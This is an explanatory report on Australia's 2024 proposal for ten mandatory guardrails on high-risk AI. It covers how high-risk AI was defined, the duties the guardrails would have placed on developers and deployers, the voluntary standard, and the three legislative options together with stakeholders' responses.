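# Australia's 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI

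## Where the proposal came from and which AI it would have covered

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", which would have been binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released them in a consultation document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) (the proposals paper). The same day he released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for businesses that wanted to start early. In December 2025 the government decided not to proceed with the guardrails and to rely on existing laws and regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory rules and a regulator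 for a much smaller group, the frontier AI companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

### From discussion paper to proposals

The proposal took fifteen months to develop, starting on 1 June 2023, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper with 20 questions. The paper's stated focus, quoted by the law firm Cornwalls in *Mind the Gap* (2023), was to find "potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape". In *Safe and responsible AI*, his release for the launch, Husic wrote that Australia already had some safeguards and should consider whether they were fit for purpose. The department received more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals. It counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

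The government responded on 17 January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Submitters had "broadly agreed" that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient where a system could cause harm. This finding reflects the opinions of people who chose to write in, not how well companies had kept such commitments. Submitters disagreed about the form of the law. Industry groups preferred amendments to existing laws, or guidance from regulators, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The government had not quite settled whether to impose mandatory safeguards. In one passage of the response it undertook to consider what mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another whether they were appropriate at all. David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, complained that there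 was "not even a timetable for any future outcomes", as iTnews reported in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*.

Work on the options started within weeks. Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, named twelve people to a temporary AI Expert Group. The group first met on 2 February 2024, and its term was set to end on 30 June. The members included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. Husic did not describe any of the twelve as working for an AI company or an industry association.

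Accounts differ on how much of the proposal was the expert group's work. The ADM+S Centre, which had three members in the group, wrote in *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the experts had "led the development". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote only that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" them. The department's wording fits better with the group's advisory remit and with the fact that its term ended two months before the proposal was published.

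In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment, until 4 October. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist whose survey research the department had cited, objected in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* that such a short window favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society.

### The case for preventive rules

Much of the Australian law that touches AI deals with harm after it occurs. A preventive (ex ante) rule applies before harm occurs, often before a product reaches the market. To justify preventive rules, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed eight traits that set AI apart from other software. AI systems can act autonomously, show general cognitive abilities by applying what they learn in one kind of task to another, adapt by learning from data, and work at a speed and scale that people cannot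 match. Their inner workings are opaque, their outputs can pass for human work, a single model can serve purposes its developer never intended, and they have spread through everyday life. Some of these traits are weak grounds for a special law, since ordinary software is also fast and ubiquitous. Autonomy and opacity matter more because they make it harder to establish who made a decision and why, which existing law depends on.

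The department also used the 2023 submissions to identify four gaps in existing law. Suppose an employer buys a CV-screening system that marks down women, and it rejects an applicant. First, accountability is unclear, because many laws presume that a person made the decision, and the fault may lie with a developer who had no dealings with her. Second, transparency is lacking, since she may not know that software rejected her, and a regulator may be unable to see how it did so. Third, Australia had few rules for how AI is trained, which is probably when the bias entered, so nobody outside the developer was in a position to catch it early. Fourth, remedies are weak, because she would have to prove discrimination with evidence she does not have. The department noted a similar real case, in which Amazon abandoned an AI hiring program that favoured men.

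The department then argued for prevention, because harm from AI can spread quickly across the economy, litigation is slow and costly, and regulation introduced after the event may already be out of date. It pointed to pharmaceuticals, chemicals and food safety, where governments have used the precautionary principle, acting before the science on a danger is settled. Australia already imposes safety duties on therapeutic goods before they go on sale. The analogy is loose, though, because a medicine has a defined use that a trial can test, whereas the department itself stressed that one AI model can have many uses and that harm depends on the setting.

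The paper also had stronger evidence for some harms than for others. It cited biased hiring software, a wrongful arrest after a false facial match, and almost 150,000 new videos on the 40 most popular deepfake pornography sites in the first three quarters of 2023. It described both the likelihood and the severity of people losing control of autonomous systems as unclear.

### Developers, deployers and models

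The guardrails would have bound developers and deployers. A developer is an organisation or person that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, for customers or within its own organisation. One company can be both. End users, the people who consume or interact with the product or are affected by it, would have had no duties.

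The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also distinguished AI models from AI systems. A model is the mathematical engine, and a system is the product built around it. In the department's example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems.

The proposal did not settle the line between developer and deployer. It defined a developer to include anyone who "adapts" a model, so a hospital that buys a model and trains it further on its own records would be a developer under the plain wording. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change a model before becoming a developer. It noted that under the European Union's AI Act, a company takes on the developer's role once it substantially modifies a high-risk system or offers it under its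 own name.

### High risk because of use

AI could have become "high-risk" by either of two routes: through its intended or foreseeable use, or because it was a GPAI model. For the use-based route, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected organisations to assess their own systems with regard to six principles:

- (a) the risk of adverse impacts on an individual's rights under Australian human rights law, without justification, and under Australia's international human rights obligations;
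- (b) the risk of harm to a person's health, whether physical or mental, or to their safety;
- (c) the risk that a person suffers defamation, an adverse legal effect or something of similar significance;
- (d) the risk of harm to groups of people, or to rights that cultural groups hold collectively;
- (e) the risk of harm to the country as a whole: its economy, society and environment, and the rule of law;
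- (f) how severe and how extensive the impacts in (a) to (e) would be.

Principle (a) refers to international obligations because Australia has no single federal human rights charter, and its federal human rights statutes mostly cover discrimination. The words "without justification" allow proportionate limits on rights, for example to protect public safety. Principle (c) matters most where people cannot opt out of a system that controls access to housing, finance or another essential service. Principle (d) covers First Nations people, among others. The examples under (e) include election deepfakes, voice-clone scams and badly designed automated environmental approvals.

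These principles are broader than the department's earlier view of high risk. According to the Australian Government's interim response, the 2023 discussion paper focused on impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. Under the 2024 principles, an AI system could count as high-risk if its use led to a lost job or a refused loan.

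Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on principle (f), because almost any system that deals with people carries some risk under (a) to (e). Principle (f) covers how many people a harm would reach, how serious and how likely it is, whether it would fall hardest on particular groups, and how well the organisation has already reduced it. The department set no scores or cut-offs. The last factor is also somewhat circular, since an organisation could cite its own voluntary safeguards as a reason why the mandatory ones did not apply.

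The department applied the principles to some borderline cases. Automated staff rostering could be high-risk because the software might ignore an employee's caring duties and so keep them out of work. That is possible discrimination under (a) and a significant effect on an individual under (c). A system that pre-fills payroll from attendance data is unlikely to be high-risk. The department did not explain the difference, but rostering determines who works, while the payroll tool only copies records of work already done.

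Facial recognition is harder to classify. Unlocking a personal phone with one's face is not necessarily a high-risk use. Retailers had begun to use the same technology against theft and anti-social behaviour, which raises questions of privacy and discrimination under (a), particularly if the biometric details are later used for criminal profiling. The department stopped short of calling retail facial recognition high-risk. Its classification would depend on what the shop did with the outputs, what danger they posed to people's rights (a) and to their health and safety (b), and whether collecting the data or acting on it had adverse legal effects (c). A retailer could have learned from this which questions to ask, but not whether the guardrails applied to its cameras.

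### Principles or a list

The EU's AI Act and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act list specific high-risk uses, such as recruitment and decisions about access to essential services, which offers more certainty than principles do. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources still proposed principles, arguing that a list can catch harmless uses and that principles adapt better as the technology changes.

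Its own workplace cases partly support this. The Canadian draft covered AI in matters relating to determinations about remuneration, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes pre-filling payroll. The EU list covers software that allocates tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, so rostering software that ignored caring duties might not be covered. But a list would have given the retailer with cameras a much better chance of a clear answer.

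The EU Act exempts some uses within its listed areas, such as systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the department was open to a similar exemption. It was also open to a list of high-risk uses, either in a new Act or as examples in official guidance. It printed a table of the EU and Canadian uses and asked whether they suited Australia. At least one reader took the table as a proposed list. In reactions collected by Scimex, Vitomir Kovanović of the University of South Australia was pleased to see education in the "suggested list of high-risk contexts".

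The department asked whether Australia should ban any uses of AI, and how to define them, but proposed no bans. The EU Act prohibits exploitative AI, deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and biometric categorisation that infers sensitive personal information. Some Australian submitters in 2023 had asked for bans on social scoring, behavioural manipulation and real-time widescale facial recognition. For defence and national security, the department's stated direction was to follow the United States and the EU in treating these uses separately from civilian ones, but it invited views on whether they needed their own category.

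### High risk because a model is general-purpose

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, so assessing its uses will always miss some of its risks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

It is unclear how many models this route would have covered, because the department described its scope inconsistently within the same document. It first limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable GPAI models" whose applications and risks nobody can fully foresee. It then proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, using a definition adapted from the Canadian draft that had no capability test. In its consultation questions, it asked whether the guardrails should apply to all such models and how high-risk ones might be identified, with options including the six principles,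 advice from a scientific panel or from government, and a technical threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. A small free model that runs on a laptop and can translate, summarise and write code meets the adapted definition but is not advanced.

The department wanted Australia's rules to align with those of other countries, since most highly capable models come from abroad, but those countries differed on which models to regulate and how. Canada's draft law treated every general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as high-risk. The EU placed a minimum set of duties on all GPAI models and further duties on those that posed "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order required reports only above certain thresholds.

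There is also a slip in the threshold question. The department's glossary defines FLOPS as floating point operations per second, which is a measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. The thresholds of 10^25 in the EU Act and 10^26 in the US order count something else, the total number of operations that go into training a model:

total operations = operations per second × seconds of training

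A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 operations per second performs 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. A law that treated either figure as a speed would have covered no model, because it would have required a machine at least a million times faster than that cluster. Any statute would have had to specify total training operations and choose between the two figures, which differ tenfold.

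Noetel told Scimex that Australia should look at how the EU aims duties at general-purpose systems that might pose systemic risks. He argued that effective regulation targets whoever is best able to manage a risk, which is usually the frontier developer when a model is a "black box" that Australian businesses cannot practically control. This is a good reason to put the heaviest duties on a few companies, but not to exempt developers of smaller general-purpose models, who still have some duties under the EU's two-tier design.

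## What the ten guardrails would have required

Under the proposal from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have had to:

1. establish and publish an accountability process;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test systems before launch and monitor them afterwards;
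5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
6. tell end users about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. let affected people challenge the use of AI or its results;
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that third parties can check;
10. undergo a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the guardrails.

The department divided these duties between developers and deployers in an attachment to the proposals paper. It meant to give each duty to whoever had the information and control to reduce the risk. For example, an employer that buys hiring software usually cannot inspect the data used to build it, and the developer cannot see how recruiters use its scores.

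The department classed as high-risk any automated CV-scanning service that determines whether a person is suitable for a job. If a software vendor builds such a tool and an employer buys it, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer, although a vendor that runs the tool online for its customers could be both.

### Before the tool goes into use

Both companies would have needed an accountability process (guardrail 1) documenting how they would comply, their data and risk policies, who was responsible for what, and how they trained staff. The employer would also have had to say who would oversee the tool once it was running. Legal accountability would have stayed with the organisation, whatever roles it gave to individuals. The department was inconsistent about publication. It first wrote that the duty should extend to publishing where this was in the public interest, such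 as when a system is in wide use, and then that organisations must make their processes public. This left it unclear whether a firm that screens fifty CVs a year would have had to publish.

For risk management (guardrail 2), the vendor would have used the six high-risk principles to identify risks, and would have had to eliminate them where possible and contain the rest with measures proportionate to their severity and likelihood. Organisations would have had to consider effects on people, groups and society before a system came into use, and the department advised involving several kinds of expert and people from affected communities. The employer would have followed the vendor's instructions and assessed the risks of its own use, for example whether the tool penalised career breaks in a job that attracts many carers. If the risks were severe enough, the right response might be not to deploy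 the tool.

The data guardrail (3) would have applied mostly to the vendor, whose training data would have had to be lawful, representative and fit for purpose. The vendor would also have had to document where the data came from, check it for biases, keep it secure and consider Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the principle that First Nations peoples govern data about themselves.

The department also wrote that "data sources must be disclosed", but did not say to whom or in how much detail. The supply-chain guardrail (8) would have required the vendor to describe its data sources to the employer, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A vendor that had bought old CVs from a recruitment agency might well call the agency's name a trade secret. The EU's AI Act is more specific about general-purpose models, whose providers must publish a summary of the training content. In Australia, the Attorney-General's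 Department was considering how this guardrail would fit with copyright law.

Before sale, the vendor would have had to test the tool against measurable criteria suited to its purpose (guardrail 4). The department gave the example of facial recognition, where developers would have to measure accuracy for different social groups. The equivalent test here might use 1,000 CVs from men and 1,000 equally strong CVs from women. If the tool shortlisted 300 of the men (30%) and 210 of the women (21%), a woman's chance of being shortlisted would be 0.7 times a man's. A test like this would have exposed the bias before it affected any real applicants. But the department set no pass mark, and it expected technical standards to supply the methods of measurement. It is therefore unclear from the proposal alone whether a vendor could have sold a tool with a ratio of 0.7.

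The vendor would also have had to build in human oversight (guardrail 5). The department accepted that live human involvement can be impractical or make some systems less reliable. In those cases, it said, developers should design the system so that a person can review its outputs afterwards and reverse a decision. With 5,000 applications for one job, the tool would need to keep the rejected ones, with enough information for a recruiter to reinstate someone. The review would help only if it happened before the employer filled the job, and the department proposed no time limit.

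### Certifying the tool

The vendor's records (guardrail 9) would have included the tool's design specifications, test methods and results, datasets, oversight measures, known limitations and risk controls. The employer would have kept records of how it deployed and used the tool. Both would have had to give their records to the relevant authorities on request.

The vendor would have used these records and the accountability process as evidence for the conformity assessment (guardrail 10), which it would have had to complete before the tool went on the market. The department left open whether the developer, a third party, or a government body or regulator would do the assessment. If the assessment was successful, the vendor would have received a certificate it could show to the public.

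The choice of assessor matters because companies tend to overrate their own practices. *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) reports findings from the Responsible AI Index 2024, commissioned by the government's National AI Centre. The index found that 78% of Australian businesses believed they were implementing AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29% of cases. On average, the organisations had adopted 12 of 38 responsible practices. The index did not test formal assessments, in which a company has to produce documents that a regulator may later read, but its findings are still a reason to doubt a vendor's self-certification.

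The tool would have needed reassessment periodically, at intervals the department did not specify, and after significant changes. Under the main text of the proposals paper, a new assessment was compulsory if a deployer retrained the system or if changes significantly affected compliance, but under the attachment one only "may be required". The main text assigned the assessment to "the organisation", which could mean either the vendor or the employer.

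### While the employer uses it

Once the tool was running, the employer would have had to monitor it for new risks, and the vendor would have had to refine it using the employer's feedback (guardrail 4). One such risk is model drift, where performance changes over time. For example, a tool trained on CVs that people wrote themselves might rank applicants differently once most of them write with a chatbot. The employer would also have had to give its recruiters the skills to understand the tool's limitations and judge its output (guardrail 5), since simply approving every ranking is not meaningful oversight.

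If the employer discovered that the tool was rejecting qualified women, it would have had to report this to the vendor (guardrail 8), which could then issue a fix. The department did not propose requiring either company to report the incident to a regulator. An authority could have asked for the records, but it would have needed some other reason to investigate.

Guardrail 6 consisted of three separate duties to inform people:

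- The employer had to tell applicants that it was using AI to make or inform decisions about them.
- If the tool interviewed applicants by chat, the employer had to tell them that they were dealing with an AI system.
- If the tool generated text, images, audio or video, the employer had to use its "best efforts" to make sure that people could detect the content as artificial.

The duty to label AI-generated content was weaker because the technology was unreliable. Developers would have had to build in labelling wherever it was technically feasible. Watermarking embeds a marker that an algorithm can detect, but the department noted that even the best techniques had technical drawbacks. In the EU's Act and the Canadian draft, the duties on AI interactions and AI-generated content also cover low-risk systems. The Australian version would have covered a low-risk chatbot only through the general-purpose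 model it used.

### When a rejected applicant complains

Guardrail 7, the duty to let people challenge AI decisions, was the only one of the ten for which the department listed no developer tasks. The employer would have needed an internal complaints process and a person responsible for stepping in when complaints arrived. It would also have had to give the applicant enough information to challenge the decision meaningfully.

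Under the guardrails, a woman turned down by a biased hiring tool would have known that software was involved, and she could have taken her complaint to someone with the power to intervene. The vendor would have owed her nothing directly, but the employer could have explained her result only if the vendor had supplied good information about the tool. The employer would also have had to report any significant failure to the vendor.

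Proving discrimination would still have been difficult. The department planned to make the records available to authorities and for conformity assessments, but not to complainants. It did not define how much information was sufficient, set a deadline for a reply, or propose compensation. If the employer dismissed her complaint, she would have had to rely on existing discrimination law, which the guardrails were meant to supplement. Her position would have improved mainly because a regulator handling her case might have been able to obtain the vendor's test results.

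### Extra duties for general-purpose models

Many vendors build their products on another company's general-purpose (GPAI) model. That company would also have counted as a developer, with some additional duties. It would have had to address risks across all its clients' foreseeable uses of the model, and each client that deployed the model would have assessed its own use.

GPAI developers would also have had to look for dangerous or emergent capabilities through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Emergent capabilities are ones that appear during training and that the developer did not anticipate. The department also wanted these developers to evaluate the model's architecture, training data and weights (the numerical values a model learns in training).

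Under the record-keeping guardrail, any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art GPAI model with "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government. The department did not specify whether disclosure should come before or after training. A developer cannot be sure of a model's emergent capabilities until it has trained the model, so advance disclosure would have to rely on some proxy for danger. The department suggested that computing power can be a significant predictor of risk, but it set no computing threshold for this duty and omitted the duty from the attachment that divided up responsibilities.

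These developers would have found the data guardrail hard to satisfy. It would have prohibited training data containing illegal and harmful material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The department had observed that the data behind the most advanced models is often too vast for people to process efficiently, and that developers may not have curated it. A developer could filter such a dataset thoroughly and still be unable to show that nothing illegal remained.

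### The voluntary version

Businesses could start on most of this work immediately. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) also has ten guardrails, and the first nine have almost the same headings as the mandatory ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Australia*, described the first nine as "identical in form". The details under the headings differ more:

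| Guardrail | How the voluntary version differed |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Adds an AI strategy and an overall owner for AI use. The heading includes the word "publish", but none of the 21 actions under it mentions publication. |
| 2. Risk management | Organisations judge risks partly against their own risk tolerance, instead of the six high-risk principles. |
| 3. Data and security | Organisations report data sources to stakeholders "where appropriate". Adds the Essential Eight, an Australian cybersecurity framework. |
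| 4. Testing and monitoring | Much more detailed. Organisations set measurable criteria for each harm, justify them in writing and test on data that the system has not trained on. |
| 5. Human oversight | Each system has an accountable person with authority to intervene. There is no specific provision for reversing decisions. |
| 6. Informing people | Organisations choose how to disclose AI use, and label AI content where stakeholders expect it. |
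| 7. Challenges | Very similar, but explicitly covers requests for remediation. |
| 8. Supply chain | Lists more information for developers to share, including relevant test results and known bias, and tells deployers to put the arrangements in contracts. |
| 9. Records | Adds an inventory of all the organisation's AI systems. Has no duty to disclose training runs to government. |
| 10. Final guardrail | Stakeholder engagement replaces conformity assessment. Organisations identify affected groups, consider their needs, and address bias and accessibility. |

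The voluntary standard applied to all AI, whatever the risk, and gave more practical detail than the proposals paper. In *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, the law firm Corrs expected the standard to help with interpreting the mandatory version. The standard's first edition was written mainly for deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses using AI. In October 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published simpler guidance with six practices, and *Guidance for AI adoption* (2026) extends the advice to developers.

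The department called stakeholder engagement critical in its introduction to the mandatory guardrails, but did not make it a separate guardrail. A worked example in the voluntary standard shows what engagement can add. A fictional chain of 15 shops considers buying facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The system is 99% accurate, so with 300 visitors a day it could misidentify three of them. When managers consult the staff, the staff ask whether the system is equally accurate for everyone, and learn that accuracy falls to 95% for particular racial groups, which makes the error rate five times as high. The chain decides not to buy the system. A conformity assessment could have found the same problem, but only if the assessor had checked the results for each group.

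For the employer with the CV-screening tool, the two versions differed most in how much its bargaining position mattered. Under the voluntary standard, deployers were meant to use contracts to get information and commitments from suppliers. A large bank could probably insist on seeing a vendor's bias tests, but a small business would often have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The mandatory version would have legally required the vendor to give both the same information.

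### Where the design was unfinished

The boundary between developer and deployer was unsettled, which would have made a large difference to the employer if it retrained the tool on its own hiring records. The department's attachment required a deployer that adds data to evaluate and protect that data, which suggests that the employer would have remained a deployer. But the plain wording of the draft definition implied that retraining would make it a developer. It would then also have taken on the vendor's duties for pre-market testing, technical documentation and conformity assessment.

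The department also asked how to define open-source models and what duties should go with them, but did not propose an answer. A developer that lets customers use a model through an application programming interface (API) still runs and controls it, whereas anyone can download and change an openly released model. The original developer may then not know who its deployers are, let alone receive their incident reports. Exempting open models altogether would encourage "open-washing", where a company calls a model open to avoid regulation.

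It also sought ways to reduce the burden on small and medium-sized businesses. Record keeping was a particular concern, and one option was to let these businesses complete less detailed documentation, as in the EU. In *Taking responsibility*, the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) expected significant compliance costs, especially for smaller firms, and suggested that organisations deal with their most significant risks first. But a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its system can do. A vendor with ten staff could screen applicants for hundreds of employers, and a rejected applicant might need the records that the vendor was excused from keeping.

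The supply of qualified assessors was uncertain too. The department acknowledged that it might need different arrangements in the short and long term, depending on how many organisations had the expertise. AIIA (2024), a technology industry association, wanted Australian assessments to align with those in other major jurisdictions. If Australia also accepted overseas assessments, it would need fewer assessors of its own, but an overseas test might not show how a tool treats Australian applicants.

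The department proposed no penalties for breaking the guardrails. Enforcement and liability would depend on which kind of law the government chose.

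## The three legal routes and what the submissions said

The guardrails needed legislation to become binding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources sought views on three options without choosing one: amend existing laws sector by sector (Option 1), pass a framework law for other laws to refer to (Option 2), or pass an Australian AI Act (Option 3). The choice would have determined who enforced the guardrails and whether they could bind a developer that no Australian regulator already supervised.

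### Amending existing laws

Under Option 1, each government agency would have reviewed the laws it manages and added any missing guardrails. For example, the agency responsible for consumer credit law might have added a duty to test credit-scoring software. The existing regulator would have enforced that duty with its existing powers.

Businesses and regulators already know the existing laws that this option would have amended, and a company working in one sector would have faced little duplication. The government could also have learned from early amendments before making later ones. The department compared this option to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in Britain, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including fairness and transparency. But by February 2024 Sunak's government was considering binding rules for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems,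 and in July Keir Starmer's new government announced plans to legislate for the most powerful models.

Australia's Online Safety Act shows how far an existing law can apply to AI. Since March 2024, a code under the Act has required search engine companies to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled search results. In June 2024, the online safety regulator also registered a standard that places duties on platforms that distribute open-source models. These rules cover more than the businesses that deploy AI, but they deal with illegal and restricted content, so they would not help someone whose bank used a biased credit model.

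The department expected Option 1 to produce different definitions and duties in different sectors. Some regulators might lack the money, expertise or will to act, and separate amendments could take longer than a single reform. The department also wrote that pre-market duties would be possible only where a regime already allowed them, as therapeutic goods law does.

Parliament could loosen that last limit by widening an Act's scope while amending it, but the result might be an odd law. For example, a credit statute would have to regulate software companies that don't lend money.

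### A framework law

Option 2 would have put the definition of high-risk AI and the ten guardrails into one new law, but they would have taken effect only when other laws referred to them. Australia already has a law of this kind, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for use under other laws.

The department expected agencies to build the guardrails into their own laws unless they had compelling policy reasons not to. Regulators could also have referred to the framework in non-binding guidance. Existing regulators would again have handled enforcement, using the penalties in their own laws, so two companies could have faced different penalties for breaking the same guardrail.

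The department listed coverage of gaps between regulatory regimes as a benefit of this option, then wrote that the option "retains gaps across regimes". The second statement fits the design better. Common definitions would have helped companies that answer to several regulators, but they could not have given any regulator authority over a developer outside the scope of its own law.

### An AI Act with carve-outs

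An AI Act would have made the guardrails directly enforceable, without amendments to other laws. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would have monitored compliance. Because the Act would have had its own scope, it could have bound developers before their products reached the market. The department expected this option to give the most consistent coverage. However, the Act might have duplicated existing duties, and establishing a regulator would have taken time and resources.

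The department drew on the EU's AI Act and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Both classify AI by risk and impose testing, transparency and accountability duties. The EU enforces its Act through a central AI Office and authorities in each of the 27 member states. The department followed the Canadian bill more closely because the Canadian government had designed it to fill gaps left by existing regulation. For example, the bill excluded AI in medical devices, which other Canadian laws already covered.

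Australia would have used similar carve-outs, with a sector's own law taking precedence where it met or exceeded the standard in the AI Act. Government agencies and regulators would have agreed on the boundaries, and the department hoped this would encourage them to clarify how their existing rules apply to AI.

Deciding whether a law "meets or exceeds" the standard would have been difficult, because a law can match some guardrails and not others. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the submission from ASIC, Australia's corporate and financial regulator, gives several examples. Licensed financial firms must already have an internal complaints process and belong to an external complaints scheme, which covers much of guardrail 7. The ban on false or misleading representations is stricter than the "best efforts" standard in guardrail 6, but neither this ban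 nor the complaints rules justify exempting a bank from testing its software.

The department suggested that an Act could exclude "regulated entities" already subject to medical-device law. Read literally, that wording would have exempted a device maker's hiring software as well as its devices.

### One foreign model in three sectors

Suppose an American company sells access to a general-purpose model. An Australian bank uses it to assess loan applications, a software firm builds it into a diagnostic device, and an employer uses it to screen CVs. The model has a bias that affects all three uses.

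If the government had amended laws sector by sector, the device firm would probably have faced the strictest checks. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, already tells developers of medical software to demonstrate the sources and quality of the text they use to train and test their models, and the firm would have needed the American company's help to demonstrate this. ASIC could have enforced any new testing duty against the bank. The employer might have faced only discrimination law, and only after a rejected applicant complained. None of these regulators would clearly have had authority over the American company, which was best placed to correct the bias at its source.

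Under a framework law, the bank, the device firm and the employer would have had the same definitions and duties, provided that Parliament had also amended the law for each sector. If it had not amended employment law, the guardrails would not have bound the employer. The American company could still have escaped the guardrails, because the sector laws mainly regulate lenders, device makers and employers.

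An AI Act would have required the American company, as a developer, to complete a conformity assessment before supplying the model. The AI regulator could also have supervised the employer. The device might have fallen under a carve-out. The AI regulator and ASIC would have had to agree on who supervised the bank.

This assumes that the Act would have applied to companies overseas. ASIC pointed out that many developers and deployers are based outside Australia, and asked whether the rules would apply to them. The department did not answer this in its description of Option 3. For the Act's main advantage to have had much practical effect, a regulator would also have needed some leverage over a foreign company, such as the power to fine its local subsidiary or stop the company from supplying the model in Australia.

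### Who supported which option

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 300 submissions by the end of the four-week consultation, and most submitters agreed to publication, according to its *Published responses*. Ornelas and colleagues counted 275 published submissions by 17 October 2024.

Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly* that Husic saw overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but division over how to do it. Ornelas and colleagues thought the responses pointed towards a possible whole-of-economy approach. Neither publication gives a count of positions, and nor does the department's page. No other official summary or independent count appears to be public, so it is not possible to say which option most submitters preferred.

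Supporters of an AI Act included consumer, human rights and scientific bodies. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), ACCAN, a network representing communications consumers, recommended an Act as a default baseline, with sector-specific rules where needed. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024) also argued for an Act, as did the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024). The media and arts union MEAA wanted clear, simple and enforceable rules, and Swan quoted its view that only an economy-wide Act would deliver safe and responsible AI.

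In the press coverage, large companies tended to oppose broad new laws. McGuire (2024) reported in *Australian AI Act* that National Australia Bank, Amazon and Atlassian were among those that wanted the government to focus on specific high-risk uses instead. The Financial Services Council supported the framework law in its *Consultation on Proposals Paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*.

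The employers' association Ai Group wanted a combination of amendments to sector-specific laws and a framework law. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) singled out workplace relations for separate treatment because employers already deal with a complex set of federal, state and territory rules.

Some bodies did not choose between the options. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, whose co-director Edward Santow sat on the government's expert group, thought either a framework law or an AI Act would work if carefully drafted. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no specific recommendations but asked for clearer definitions.

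The technology industry association AIIA changed its emphasis within a month. On launch day, AIIA (2024) welcomed the proposal and urged the government to adopt the guardrails quickly and aim to implement them before the next election. It also said it was an active participant in the expert group, although Husic had not described any member as working for an industry association.

By 4 October, the AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) was warning against "a rush into legislation" and about the burden on smaller companies. The AIIA still supported a narrow version of the framework option, so the two positions are not contradictory. But it also wanted the government to map the AI supply chain, simulate the effects of the proposals and set up an industry trial, which would have been hard to finish before an election due by May 2025. It wanted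 the framework to consist of principles and standards "rather than explicit legislation", which would have left little for other laws to activate.

### Gaps or overlaps

ASIC thought that either sector amendments or a framework law would keep regulators' responsibilities clear, and that the framework would give more consistency. It argued that a new AI regulator would have unclear boundaries with existing regulators and make less use of their industry knowledge. Companies would have to work out how several regimes applied to them, and consumers would find it harder to know where to seek redress. Yet ASIC conceded that an AI Act would "likely cure" the gaps in coverage. This concession is especially credible because ASIC had an institutional reason to prefer the options that left enforcement with existing regulators.

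The Tech Council of Australia, which represents companies such as Canva and Telstra, told the department that a new regulator would be slow and costly to establish and would concentrate expertise in one place, Swan reported. The department, however, had hoped that a specialist regulator would share its expertise with other regulators. A small regulator with a few dozen specialists could advise them, but it could also hire those specialists away from them.

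The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from the government's independent economic advisory body, ruled out an AI Act. The commission argued that courts would have to settle the scope of a new Act, whereas rules that courts have already tested give companies more certainty. It added that the government could increase regulators' funding if they lacked the resources to deal with AI. The funding point is fair, but the argument about certainty best supports leaving existing law unchanged, because a guardrail added to a credit statute would be just as untested as one in an AI Act. If Parliament added the guardrail to several statutes, courts might have to interpret it separately in each.

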